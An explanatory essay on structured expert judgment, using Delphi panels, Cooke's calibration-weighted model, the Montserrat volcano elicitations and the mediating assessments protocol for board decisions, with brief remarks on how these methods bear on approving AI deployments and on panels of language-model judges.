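# Structured expert judgment: how it is done, how well it has worked, and what it suggests for approving AI deployments

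## What structured expert judgment is, and when it is needed

Structured expert judgment is expert opinion that an organiser collects and combines by a procedure fixed before anyone answers. The organiser decides which questions to ask, whether the experts may talk to one another, how to merge their answers, and when anyone may give an overall verdict. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the aim as using expert judgments as scientific data. Volcanologists, nuclear engineers and dam engineers have used such procedures for decades, mostly on dangers too rare or too new for ordinary statistics. A company deciding whether to release a new AI model is in a similar position because it has test results but no long record of comparable releases from which to calculate the chance of serious harm.

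In 1998, officials on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, faced a decision of this kind. They had to decide when people could return to Salem, a settlement near the edge of the danger area around the Soufrière Hills volcano. The volcano had become active in July 1995 after some 400 years of quiet. In June 1997 it killed at least 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice, and that September scientists recommended evacuating all of Salem. In *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998) estimated the yearly risk of death at about 1 in 450 for someone living in Salem full time, compared with 1 in 100 in the zone nearest the volcano and 1 in 200,000 in the far north. They knew of no earlier eruption during which anyone had calculated such risks.

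By August 1998 the scientists judged the threat to Salem much reduced, and officials withdrew their advice to stay away, according to ReliefWeb's *Situation update on the Montserrat emergency*. Officials then waited for a health assessment of the ash still in the streets, and Salem reopened on 30 September. *Montserrat This Week* (1998), the Governor's Office bulletin that announced the reopening, also reported that rockfalls and small earthquakes had increased that week.

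Specialists could measure ash levels and say whether they were acceptable, but no instrument could measure the chance that the volcano would send an avalanche of hot gas and ash towards Salem in the coming months. The scientists disagreed about that chance, although the volcano was among the most closely monitored in the world. Expert judgment is for problems like the eruption. Where a good physical model exists, it is usually the better choice. Baxter and colleagues, for example, calculated the danger from falling rock fragments numerically and used expert opinion only for quantities that no model could yet supply.

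Even with a perfect probability, someone would still have had to decide how much risk was acceptable. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) note in *Risk assessment case history* that neither Montserrat nor anywhere else has established criteria for tolerable volcanic risk. Volcanologists can estimate the chance of an eruption, but they have no special authority on whether a family should accept a 1 in 450 chance of death to live at home.

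### Between the impression and the formula

The least structured way to use an expert is to ask for an overall opinion. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, describes the result on Guadeloupe in 1976. The authorities remembered the 1902 eruption on nearby Martinique, which killed as many as 29,000 people, and ordered an evacuation that lasted several months. The feared eruption never developed. Scientists quarrelled in public with each other, with journalists and with politicians, and their field lost much of its credibility.

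Some of the trouble with overall opinions comes from how people form them. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo, Olivier Sibony and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, draws on research into job interviews to describe three weaknesses. An overall impression is more coherent than the facts behind it, it forms early and changes slowly, and it gives facts the wrong weight. For example, a tall candidate with a deep voice may seem a born leader. A volcanologist who decides in the first week that a volcano is calming down can go wrong in the same ways, reading each ambiguous tremor as support for that view.

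A formula avoids these weaknesses because the same inputs always produce the same output. Seismologists have one for aftershocks, which die away after an earthquake according to a well-established law. After New Zealand's White Island erupted in 2019, the volcanologist Brad Scott told the NZ Herald, in *So how did scientists work out probabilities?*, that for volcanoes "that doesn't exist". Scott's agency instead polled its scientists and used their answers to judge the risk to people returning to the island.

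Formulas exist for the decision itself, but someone has to supply the inputs. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, treats the return of evacuees as a daily decision. Another day of evacuation costs a day's accommodation and lost work, but it protects people from an eruption that might begin that day. If *c* is the daily cost, *p* the chance that an eruption begins that day and *L* the loss it would cause among people who had returned, waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *c* were $50,000 and *L*, with some value placed on lives, were $100 million, the break-even probability would be 1 in 2,000. An expert who puts *p* at 1 in 200 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 20,000 would then reach opposite conclusions using the same formula, so the quality of the decision depends on how officials obtain *p*.

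Between these extremes, an organiser can structure the questions, the contact between experts, the way their answers are combined, and the timing of the verdict.

"Is Salem safe?" is a poor question, because two experts can agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Baxter and colleagues replaced it with a series of narrower questions. They asked how likely a collapse of a given size was in the volcano's lava dome in the next six months, how likely it was to affect a particular place, what share of the people there it would hit, and how far a warning would reduce the toll. Multiplying the answers gives a risk. For one scenario, a collapse of 10 million cubic metres with flows down the valley beside Salem, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10 and an expected five deaths. Aspinall adds that the organiser must spell out the background assumptions, because otherwise each expert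 will make different ones and their answers will vary for reasons unrelated to the volcano.

Experts who talk to each other can share what they know, but the most senior or talkative person can also sway the rest. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi with four steps (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets experts discuss the question without seeking consensus.

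Once the experts have answered, they can argue until they agree on a single answer, or the organiser can average their answers. Aspinall, citing a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, reports that simple averaging rules tend to do better than both elaborate mathematical models and negotiated agreement. The same review found that groups usually beat a lone expert, although the best individual in a group sometimes beats the group. Cooke's classical model builds on that exception by giving more weight in the average to experts who have done well on test questions.

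Forming an overall verdict early biases the judgments that follow. In the mediating assessments protocol, which Lovallo and co-authors propose for company boards, people score each dimension of a decision separately and don't discuss the overall verdict until all the scores are complete. They can then reach the verdict by applying a fixed formula to the scores or by weighing them in their heads.

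### Ranges, calibration, bias and noise

Early Delphi panels usually asked each expert for a single number. Aspinall objects that this doesn't show how unsure the expert is, which officials often most need to know in a dangerous situation. The usual remedy is to ask for three numbers.

Suppose a volcanologist must say how far the next large avalanche of hot ash will travel down a valley, and answers 2, 3.5 and 6 kilometres. These are the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles, meaning that in the volcanologist's view there is a 5 percent chance that the true distance will be below 2 kilometres, a 50 percent chance that it will be below 3.5, and a 95 percent chance that it will be below 6. Together they give a rough probability distribution, with 5 percent of the probability below the lowest number, 45 percent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 percent above the highest. A village 6 kilometres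 down the valley therefore has, in the volcanologist's view, a 1 in 20 chance of being in the avalanche's path, which a decision-maker could not learn from a single estimate of 3.5 kilometres.

We need more than one avalanche to tell whether the volcanologist's ranges are any good, but twenty questions are enough. An expert is well calibrated if the true answers fall within the stated ranges as often as the expert said they would. Over twenty questions, about one true value should lie below the lowest number, nine in each middle interval, and one above the highest, though chance will cause some variation. Aspinall suggests that three or four values outside the outer limits, where two would be expected, are no cause for alarm, while ten or more point to ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place. These thresholds are reasonable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would have four or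 more misses in twenty about 13 percent of the time, and ten or more only about seven times in a million. An expert can be well calibrated with ranges too wide to be of much use, so Cooke's method also scores how concentrated the distributions are.

Errors in a panel come in two kinds, which call for different remedies. Suppose that the avalanche in fact travels 4 kilometres, and compare the middle estimates of two panels of four experts:

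| Panel | Estimates (km) | Average | Error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 too low |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | none |

Panel A is biased, meaning that its members err in the same direction. Panel B is noisy, meaning that its members' judgments vary when they ought to be the same. The individual experts in the two panels are about equally inaccurate. Their average squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates, is about 2.3 for panel A and 2.5 for panel B. Averaging the estimates removes the error in panel B but does not reduce it in panel A. However, panel A looks much more trustworthy to an official who does not yet know the true distance, because its members agree.

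Noise is easy to detect by giving several experts the same case and comparing their answers. Lovallo and co-authors report that when companies do this, the evaluations of supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50 percent or more. Bias is harder to detect because the experts' answers must be compared with the true answer.

### When the true answer may never come

Specialists use the term "target question" for the unknown on which the decision maker needs the experts' view. Colson and Cooke point out that researchers rarely get to observe the answers to these questions, which is the reason for consulting experts.

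Even when the outcome is known, it does not always show whether an estimate was right. If the true risk in Salem had been ten times the estimate, or about 1 in 45 a year, any one resident would still have had a 98 percent chance of surviving the year, so a quiet year would have provided little evidence about who was right. The decision can also prevent some outcomes from being observed. If officials keep a village empty and an avalanche buries it, they learn that the danger was real, but not how many people would have heeded a warning and escaped. Montserrat later became a partial exception, because scientists there made forecasts for so many years that they could score them against events.

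Most panels meet once and have no such record. Cooke instead tests the experts on seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the organiser knows or will soon learn. On Montserrat the organisers hurriedly drew up a small set, asking the experts to estimate, among other things, the percentage of deaths worldwide due to avalanches of hot ash and the cost of a well-known evacuation. The method rests on the assumption that someone who gives honest ranges for such quantities will also do so for the target question. Aspinall calls this assumption fundamental and concedes that it is harder to justify for volcanoes than for weather, where forecasters can check themselves against precisely defined outcomes.

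There is good reason to test experts, even imperfectly. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 studies that used Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were "statistically accurate", its term for well calibrated. These were specialists answering questions from their own fields, so their credentials alone would not have shown a decision maker whose ranges to rely on.

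### Where the methods came from

The methods arose separately. Delphi is the oldest. Sackman, in a report for the American research institute RAND, traces it to work there in the late 1940s. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it over the next two decades. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows the participants in separate cubicles rather than around a table. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, took six experiments as a sign that the technique might be useful in military, educational and business planning, and looked forward to each expert having a computer console that fed back the group's answer.

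Engineers wanted probabilities to put into risk calculations for complex installations, and Colson and Cooke, following an earlier overview, date structured expert judgment in its modern sense to large engineering studies from 1975. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed scoring the experts and weighting them by their scores. They developed the method for risk assessment at the European Space Agency, and by 2006 analysts had used it in 45 commissioned studies, with panels of 4 to 77 people. In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo, with Guadeloupe in mind, suggested that volcanologists adopt it. The volcano on Montserrat erupted the following year, and within weeks the scientists there held their first elicitations (formal questioning of experts). *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano* (Tadini, 2022) still cites Montserrat as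 the classic successful use of the approach in a volcanic crisis.

The idea of delaying the verdict comes from research on hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli army, saw that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty, and a plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had.

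## Splitting the decision into separately scored dimensions

Kahneman's army interview became the model for the mediating assessments protocol, which Lovallo, Sibony and Kahneman published in 2019 for boards, investment committees and other groups that must make yes-or-no decisions from a lot of information. The group chooses a few dimensions in advance, and people score each one on its own evidence, without consulting one another or considering the other dimensions. The scores are called "mediating" because they come between the evidence and the final decision.

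### A company acquisition, step by step

The main example in the 2019 article is a large company considering buying another. Normally a deal team investigates the target and writes a report with a chapter on each issue, and the board then discusses the report and votes. Lovallo and co-authors consider this process thorough but liken it to an unstructured interview, because the directors base their verdict on an overall impression that forms as they go along. As enthusiasm for the deal builds, a serious problem can end up in an appendix.

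Under the protocol, the deal team does the same research but ends each chapter with a rating of how strongly its evidence favours the deal. The rating ignores how important the topic is, so a poor cultural fit gets a low score even from someone who thinks culture hardly matters. At the board meeting, the directors take the chapters in order. For each chapter, every director decides alone whether to accept the team's rating, and then the board discusses it. The directors don't comment on the deal as a whole until they have finished the last chapter and can see all the ratings side by side.

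The table shows how this might look, using invented percentile scores. A score of 70 means that the evidence is more favourable than in 70 percent of comparable past acquisitions.

| Dimension | Deal team | Five directors, scoring alone | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden liabilities | 60 | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 | 55 |
| Extra revenue | 85 | 40, 55, 70, 80, 85 | 60 |
| Cost savings | 70 | 65, 70, 70, 75, 75 | 70 |
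| Management | 65 | 55, 60, 60, 65, 70 | 60 |
| Cultural fit | 30 | 15, 20, 25, 25, 35 | 25 |

The directors roughly agree about cost savings, but their scores for extra revenue run from 40 to 85. In an open discussion, the director at 40 might have kept quiet after hearing a colleague praise the sales forecast. Here the board sees the gap and asks about it, and the director explains that the two companies already share many customers. The board settles on 60. When the chair displays the final scores, cultural fit is only 25, and the directors have to debate whether the savings are worth a probable clash between the two workforces. The protocol sets no fixed weights for the scores, so the directors must use their judgment.

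Percentiles help make different raters' scores comparable. Malin, who studied charity evaluators for a master's thesis in cognitive science, points out that some raters are stricter than others, and that comparing cases with each other removes this source of variation. A venture capital firm in the 2019 article keeps a list of dozens of founders it has met. Its committee members ask whether a new founder's technical skills match those of the few best on the list or those in the second quarter. When the firm used words instead, readers could take "strong" as praise or as a hint of doubt, depending on what they already thought. A board that makes one large acquisition in ten years has no such list and must borrow comparisons from its industry, so its percentiles will be rougher.

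In *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, a podcast interview by the Alliance for Decision Education, Kahneman said he would avoid judgments of probability wherever possible. People find it much easier to rate how promising an investment is than how likely it is to succeed. But nobody can check a rating of "five out of seven for promising" against events, as an organiser can with a large enough set of probabilities.

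Some dimensions can decide the outcome alone. If the deal team discovers accounting fraud, the board doesn't need to score cultural fit. Lovallo and co-authors therefore advise groups to evaluate make-or-break dimensions first, such as whether a new technology works at all before what it costs. They don't say how low a score must be to end the evaluation. A board would do well to set that threshold beforehand, since directors who like the deal will be tempted to accept a low score. A good score on the most important dimension may also influence the later scores if it is evaluated first.

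Giving each dimension to different people reduces that risk. The acquisition example does not do this, since one deal team writes every chapter and the directors watch the scores accumulate. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from the 2021 book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommends keeping the assessments as independent of one another as possible. A summary by The Uncertainty Project more specifically recommends having different people work on different dimensions at the same time.

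### Why the scores should be independent

An interviewer who decides early that a candidate is an extrovert tends to ask questions that confirm it. Kahneman told the Alliance for Decision Education that interviewers often spend most of an unstructured interview justifying their first impression, so they learn little from the rest of it. Boards can make the same mistake when choosing a factory site. Lovallo and co-authors write that once a favourite emerges, the group exaggerates its benefits and underestimates its costs.

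The "halo effect" is the tendency of one good feature to raise the ratings of unrelated ones. For instance, investors who have just seen an impressive product demonstration may rate the management team too highly, although the demonstration is weak evidence that the managers can run a company.

A halo effect removes much of the benefit of having several scores. If each of *n* scores has a random error with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the error in their average has variance *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With six scores and independent errors (*r* = 0), this is one sixth of the variance of a single score. If a shared first impression raises *r* to 0.5, it is 58 percent, so averaging the six scores reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones. The agreement among the six scores would also make the board more confident than it should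 be.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman named the psychologist Gary Klein as a fierce opponent of the idea that intuition should wait. Kahneman conceded that quick intuition works for chess masters, athletes and fire captains, but argued that chief executives have rarely had the chance to acquire that kind of expertise. This seems right for acquisitions, because most boards make too few to learn much from the results.

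### Evidence from interviews

Kahneman told the Israeli army's interviewers to score recruits on six traits, one at a time, instead of following their intuition. The interviewers, who were bright and well trained, were furious, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after the sixth score and make an intuitive judgment of the recruit.

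Some months later the army had data on how the recruits were performing. To Kahneman's surprise, the intuitive rating at the end was as accurate as the average of the six scores, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. The army adopted a combined final score.

Averaging two equally good predictors can give a better prediction than either one alone if they make different errors. If each has a correlation of *v* with later performance and *ρ* with the other, their average (on a common scale) has a correlation with performance of *v* × √(2/(1 + *ρ*)). With made-up values of 0.4 for *v* and 0.6 for *ρ*, the average's correlation is about 0.45. The interviewers' closing impressions must therefore have contained information that the six scores did not.

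Kahneman told this story from memory nearly seventy years later and gave no figures. The army had also changed several things at once, including the questions, the scoring and the timing of the overall rating, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of them. In *An objective group questionnaire as a substitute for a personal interview*, Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982) tried replacing the Israeli army's interview with a questionnaire that recruits completed in groups. It predicted performance in elementary training, as judged by commanders and peers, about as well as the interview did. Standard questions may therefore account for much of the predictive accuracy, whether or not an interviewer asks them.

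Research on hiring provides much more data. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restate the results of their 2022 review, which estimated the average validity of structured interviews at .42 and of unstructured ones at .19. Validity here is the correlation between interview scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Squaring it gives the share of variation in performance that the scores account for, about 18 percent for structured interviews and 4 percent for unstructured ones.

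Suppose an employer interviews two random candidates and picks the one who scores higher. If scores and performance follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the employer will pick the better performer about 64 percent of the time with a structured interview and about 56 percent with an unstructured one, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

These figures include statistical corrections for two problems that weaken the correlation. Supervisors rate performance imperfectly, and employers observe only the people they hired, whose scores usually cover a narrower range than those of all applicants. A widely cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter had put the two validities at .51 and .38. Sackett and colleagues showed that such reviews often overcorrected for the narrower range. The reviewers took the size of the correction from studies of job applicants and applied it to studies of existing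 employees, which make up about 80 percent of the total and usually involve little narrowing. The new estimates are lower for both kinds of interview, but the gap between them is wider.

The validity of structured interviews also varies a great deal. In about one setting in ten, it is below .18, slightly worse than that of the average unstructured interview. A summary by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, calls for research into why. Until the reasons are known, an organisation that copies the form of a structured interview can't count on the average benefit.

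### Tests closer to the protocol

Employers can compare interview scores with the later work of many people they hired, but a board makes few acquisitions and rarely learns how a company it declined to buy would have worked out. The case for the protocol rests mostly on the analogy between the two kinds of decision. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial comparing the whole protocol with ordinary deliberation. The evidence in the 2019 article is the experience of the venture capital firm, whose members said that the new routine saved time and that they believed it had led to better decisions on several investments. Lovallo and co-authors acknowledged that measuring the effects would take years.

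Psychologists have, however, tested the step of scoring dimensions separately. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to use separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes therefore asked people at scientific conventions to rate presentations, either with one overall score or with a score on each of five criteria (*Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, 2006). In four of six sessions, the raters who used separate criteria agreed with each other more closely, and in three of those the difference was statistically significant. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

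Better agreement means less noise, but raters can agree on a wrong answer. Some of the improvement may also come simply from combining five ratings, because their random errors partly cancel out.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) examined how well ratings reflected the information people had. In two experiments on colleges, the combined separate ratings followed the colleges' characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. They also matched people's choices between pairs of colleges better when people rated 10 colleges, but not when they rated 60. A third experiment, on job applicants, tested whether people like overall ratings because they make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate reasons. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics.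 Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings, much as Kahneman's interviewers had.

Village Capital's *Smarter Systems* comes closer to business decisions. The study found that the organisation's standard framework for evaluating startups reduced overvaluation of those led by men, and that more structure could improve evaluation of those led by women. That framework is not the mediating assessments protocol, though, and fairer evaluations don't necessarily lead to better investments.

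*Time to REFLECT* (2026) measured accuracy directly, but its judges were language models assessing the work of AI research agents. The models were more accurate when they judged individual steps or passages than the work as a whole. Explicit scoring dimensions helped most when stronger models assessed finished reports. For weaker models, the extra structure could add noise to their judgments. People may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test a scoring sheet before relying on it.

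### How the protocol can fail

Many organisations may never score dimensions separately. None of the charity evaluators in Malin's survey gave different criteria to different people or otherwise kept the assessments separate. In interviews, evaluators said this would be hard, partly because they had too few staff. The survey also showed that evaluators did not always use their published criteria.

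If dimensions overlap, the same evidence counts more than once. In the invented acquisition, the deal team's five scores average 62. Suppose the team adds "growth prospects" and "market position", and scores both at 85 because of the same sales forecast it used to score extra revenue at 85. The average rises to 69 although nobody has learned anything new. Leaving out the average does not solve the problem, because the directors still see three high scores that will all be wrong if the one forecast is wrong. An organiser can check for overlap in advance by asking whether any single error would change more than one score.

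An omitted dimension is harder to notice. If nobody has listed the chance that regulators will block the merger, the board may look at its five scores and assume it has covered everything. The ban on general remarks can make this worse, since a director who thinks of the regulators halfway through has no obvious time to bring them up. The open discussion at the end gives the board a chance to catch the omission, and the army's closing intuitive ratings may have been useful for a similar reason. Groups that make the same kind of decision repeatedly can also review past cases and revise their list.

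In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler objects more generally that lists of criteria for grading students do not capture the full complexity of judgments about quality and can distort the grades. On this view, a better list would only partly solve the problem, and overall appraisal deserves more study than its critics have given it.

People may also adjust the scores to fit a verdict they have already reached. A director who wants the deal can raise the cultural fit score from 25 to 45 and say they reconsidered the evidence. Kahneman told the Alliance for Decision Education that people often reach a conclusion first and invent the reasons afterwards, so making the reasons explicit is not enough. People have to score each dimension before they reach a conclusion. An organiser can record each person's scores before the meeting and ask for new evidence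 whenever someone changes one. This won't help if the deal team was set on buying from the start. The board then needs scores from people with no stake in the deal.

Even honest scores leave room for bias when someone combines them. On the board, the director who wants the deal could leave the score for cultural fit at 25 but decide that culture matters less this time. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this commensuration bias. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen, 2022) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine rankings or votes, to argue that reviewers of grant proposals often cannot avoid it.

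## Collecting estimates from a panel: Delphi and its successors

When part of a decision needs numerical estimates from a panel, the organiser has to decide how much the experts may learn about one another's answers, and when. Open discussion lets forceful people sway the rest, but without any exchange, a mistake that a colleague could have quickly corrected goes into the average. Delphi and the IDEA protocol are two compromises between these extremes.

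### Delphi round by round

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) defined the procedure by three features. Members answer anonymously, which weakens the influence of dominant people. They answer in several rounds, and between rounds the organiser controls what they see, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the panel can finish even if members still disagree.

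In the first round, each member fills in the same questionnaire alone. The organiser then calculates the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the second round, members see these figures and answer again, and they may repeat their first answer. Many organisers also ask the people with the highest and lowest answers to explain them in writing, and circulate an edited version of the explanations before a third round. The result is the median of the answers in the last round.

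Suppose that seven engineers estimate how many of a country's dams will need emergency repairs next year (the numbers are invented):

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 12 |

After round 1 the engineers learn that the median is 10 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 6 to 20. A and G, who are outside that range, move to its edges. The median rises only because C reconsiders and goes from 8 to 12, past the old median. If C had moved to 10, the median would still be 10. Dalkey pointed out that moving answers towards the median cannot improve it unless somebody crosses it.

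The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. Suppose the median answer is that 10 dams need repairs, and the true number turns out to be 30. At least half of the panel said 10 or fewer, and none of those answers was closer to 30 than the median.

### Why the first answers should be independent

The formula in the previous section for scores with a shared first impression also applies to a panel. If each of *n* experts has an error with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, the variance of their average is *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. Adding experts shrinks the second term, (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*, but doesn't change the first, *rs*².

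With nine experts and *s* = 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.33 if the errors are independent and 0.68 if *r* is 0.4. When *r* is 0.4, the average of nine experts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and expanding the panel to a hundred would only reduce the standard deviation to 0.64.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels, in which 698 experts had answered questions with known answers. He recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution, and the average correlation between experts in these positions was 0.39. Experts in such panels usually answer separately, so most of the correlation probably comes from what they already had in common. Cooke notes that they have similar training, read the same literature and often know each other.

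Panels of language models have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine models judging the same items had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

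Collecting first answers privately prevents contact between experts from making their errors more correlated, but it can't remove the correlation that already exists. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. The organiser can best reduce the remaining correlation by recruiting people who are likely to make different mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller, often much smaller, number of independent ones. A tenth volcanologist from the same institute may therefore add less information than one from elsewhere.

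### What the RAND experiments found

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer factual questions with answers in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers.

On 220 questions, the groups saw the median and quartiles of their first answers and then answered again. The median changed on 140 of these questions, moving closer to the truth on 89 (64 percent) and further away on 51. None of the eleven groups had more medians get worse than get better, although Dalkey conceded that the improvements were small.

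Dalkey tested whether people's estimates improve simply because they think again. He had two groups answer 20 questions each, then answer them a second time without feedback. Their medians got better on 13 questions and worse on 16, so thinking again was not enough to improve the estimates.

Feedback seems to have worked because the better-informed students were less likely to change their answers. Those who kept their first answers had generally been closer to the truth than those who changed them, and the people furthest from the median changed most. As they moved towards the median, the group's answer shifted towards the answers of those who had kept theirs. Dalkey also found some movement towards the truth that this did not explain, but the movement towards the median was much stronger.

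The comparison with meetings was smaller, with ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by anonymous questionnaire and ten in a discussion with a set agenda. The questionnaire gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaire would still do at least this well about 13 percent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the questionnaire is better.

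Dalkey found support in a doctoral study by Campbell, in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Compared with groups that could work however they liked, Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two. Campbell then asked all the groups to meet and agree on answers for a few of the indices. The Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, but the other groups' forecasts got better in six of nine. Discussion therefore did not always make forecasts worse, and its effect may depend on what people have already exchanged.

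### Sackman's attack and the later tests

RAND itself published the harshest criticism of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the conventional version until it had been validated. He wrote that organisers asked vague questions and had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. He also wrote that panel members gave snap judgments on complex issues, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He called the panels' agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

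Sackman admitted that he had argued from examples and had not compared Delphi with rival techniques. In his summary, he described the claim that most Delphi results are unreliable as "suggested, but not proven."

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, later reviewed the experiments that had made such comparisons. Delphi groups beat statistical groups, which pool individual answers without any exchange, in 12 studies and lost in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. Leaving out the ties, chance alone would produce a score of 12 to 2 or better less than 1 percent of the time, but 5 to 1 or better about 11 percent of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is therefore weaker than it looks. These counts also don't show how large the wins were.

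The review is evidence against the charge that Delphi had no experimental support. It can't resolve Sackman's complaints about vague questions and poorly chosen experts, because these are faults in how people run real panels, and experimenters usually avoid them. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group procedures, so much of the benefit may come from having some structure rather than Delphi's in particular.

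They also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea, particularly in its members' expertise and the kind of feedback they receive. There are practical reasons for this. To score a panel, an experimenter needs questions with known answers that the members can't recall, which is why Dalkey chose almanac questions. The organiser of a real panel may ask when a new technology will arrive, but an experimenter would have to wait years to score the answers. When the questions are about general knowledge, experimenters have little reason to pay for specialists if students are available. Medians and quartiles are also quick to calculate and easy to standardise as feedback, whereas written reasons differ from group to group and somebody has to collect and edit them.

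As a result, the experiments may understate what Delphi can do. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa all know roughly the same things, but a hydrologist and a structural engineer could each tell the other something new about a dam. Rowe and Wright thought that a Delphi closer to the ideal might well perform better. But established experts may defend their first answers more stubbornly than students do. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that validation studies are few and often don't describe the relevant conditions.

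### Numbers or reasons

When feedback consists only of numbers, panelists learn that their answer is unusual but not why others disagree, and the easiest response is to move towards the middle. Suppose engineer G said 40 because she knew of a faulty batch of gates. If she moved to 20, she would discard the most useful information on the panel, and nobody else would ever hear about the gates.

Dalkey nevertheless found no benefit from sharing reasons. In one experiment, members wrote down their reasons if their second-round answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers, and everyone read a summary before the third round. The panel's answers improved no more than those of a control group that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment with written reasons, answers improved in the second round and then got worse.

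But these students had only opinions to share, as Dalkey acknowledged, because nobody gave them new facts during the sessions. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites later research in which sharing information did improve Delphi-style forecasts. The two results are compatible if sharing reasons helps mainly when the reasons contain a fact that others lack or reveal that somebody has misread the question. Reasons are more likely to do either in a panel of specialists than among students answering an almanac quiz.

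### Agreement is not accuracy

Delphi panels usually converge, and organisers often treat this as success. Khodyakov, a researcher at RAND, describes a typical process in which the panel continues until it reaches consensus or completes a set number of rounds. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that consensus has no established definition, and that studies have set the threshold anywhere from 51 to 80 percent agreement.

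Dalkey's data show why agreement is a poor reason to stop. In the first round, the median was on average further from the truth when the answers were more spread out, so agreement between people who had not yet seen each other's answers was some evidence of accuracy. After feedback, the spread shrank much more than the error did, and a given spread now went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. In the invented dam panel, the range narrows from 36 to 14 although the engineers have learned nothing except each other's numbers.

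Cooke's 40 panels give another reason to be cautious about agreement. In one of his measures, two experts agree on a question if their 90 percent ranges both contain the true value or both miss it. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the better calibrated ones in well-calibrated panels and the worse calibrated ones in poorly calibrated panels. Across all the panels, the average correlation between agreement and calibration was close to zero (−0.08). An official who sees only that the experts agree therefore can't tell whether the panel is well calibrated.

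This is consistent with Dalkey's first-round result, because he compared questions answered by similar groups, while Cooke compared experts within panels and then panels with each other. A wide spread on one question is a reason to doubt that answer, but a panel with a narrow spread on every question may still be unreliable. It is therefore sensible to fix the number of rounds in advance and to report the first answers along with the final ones.

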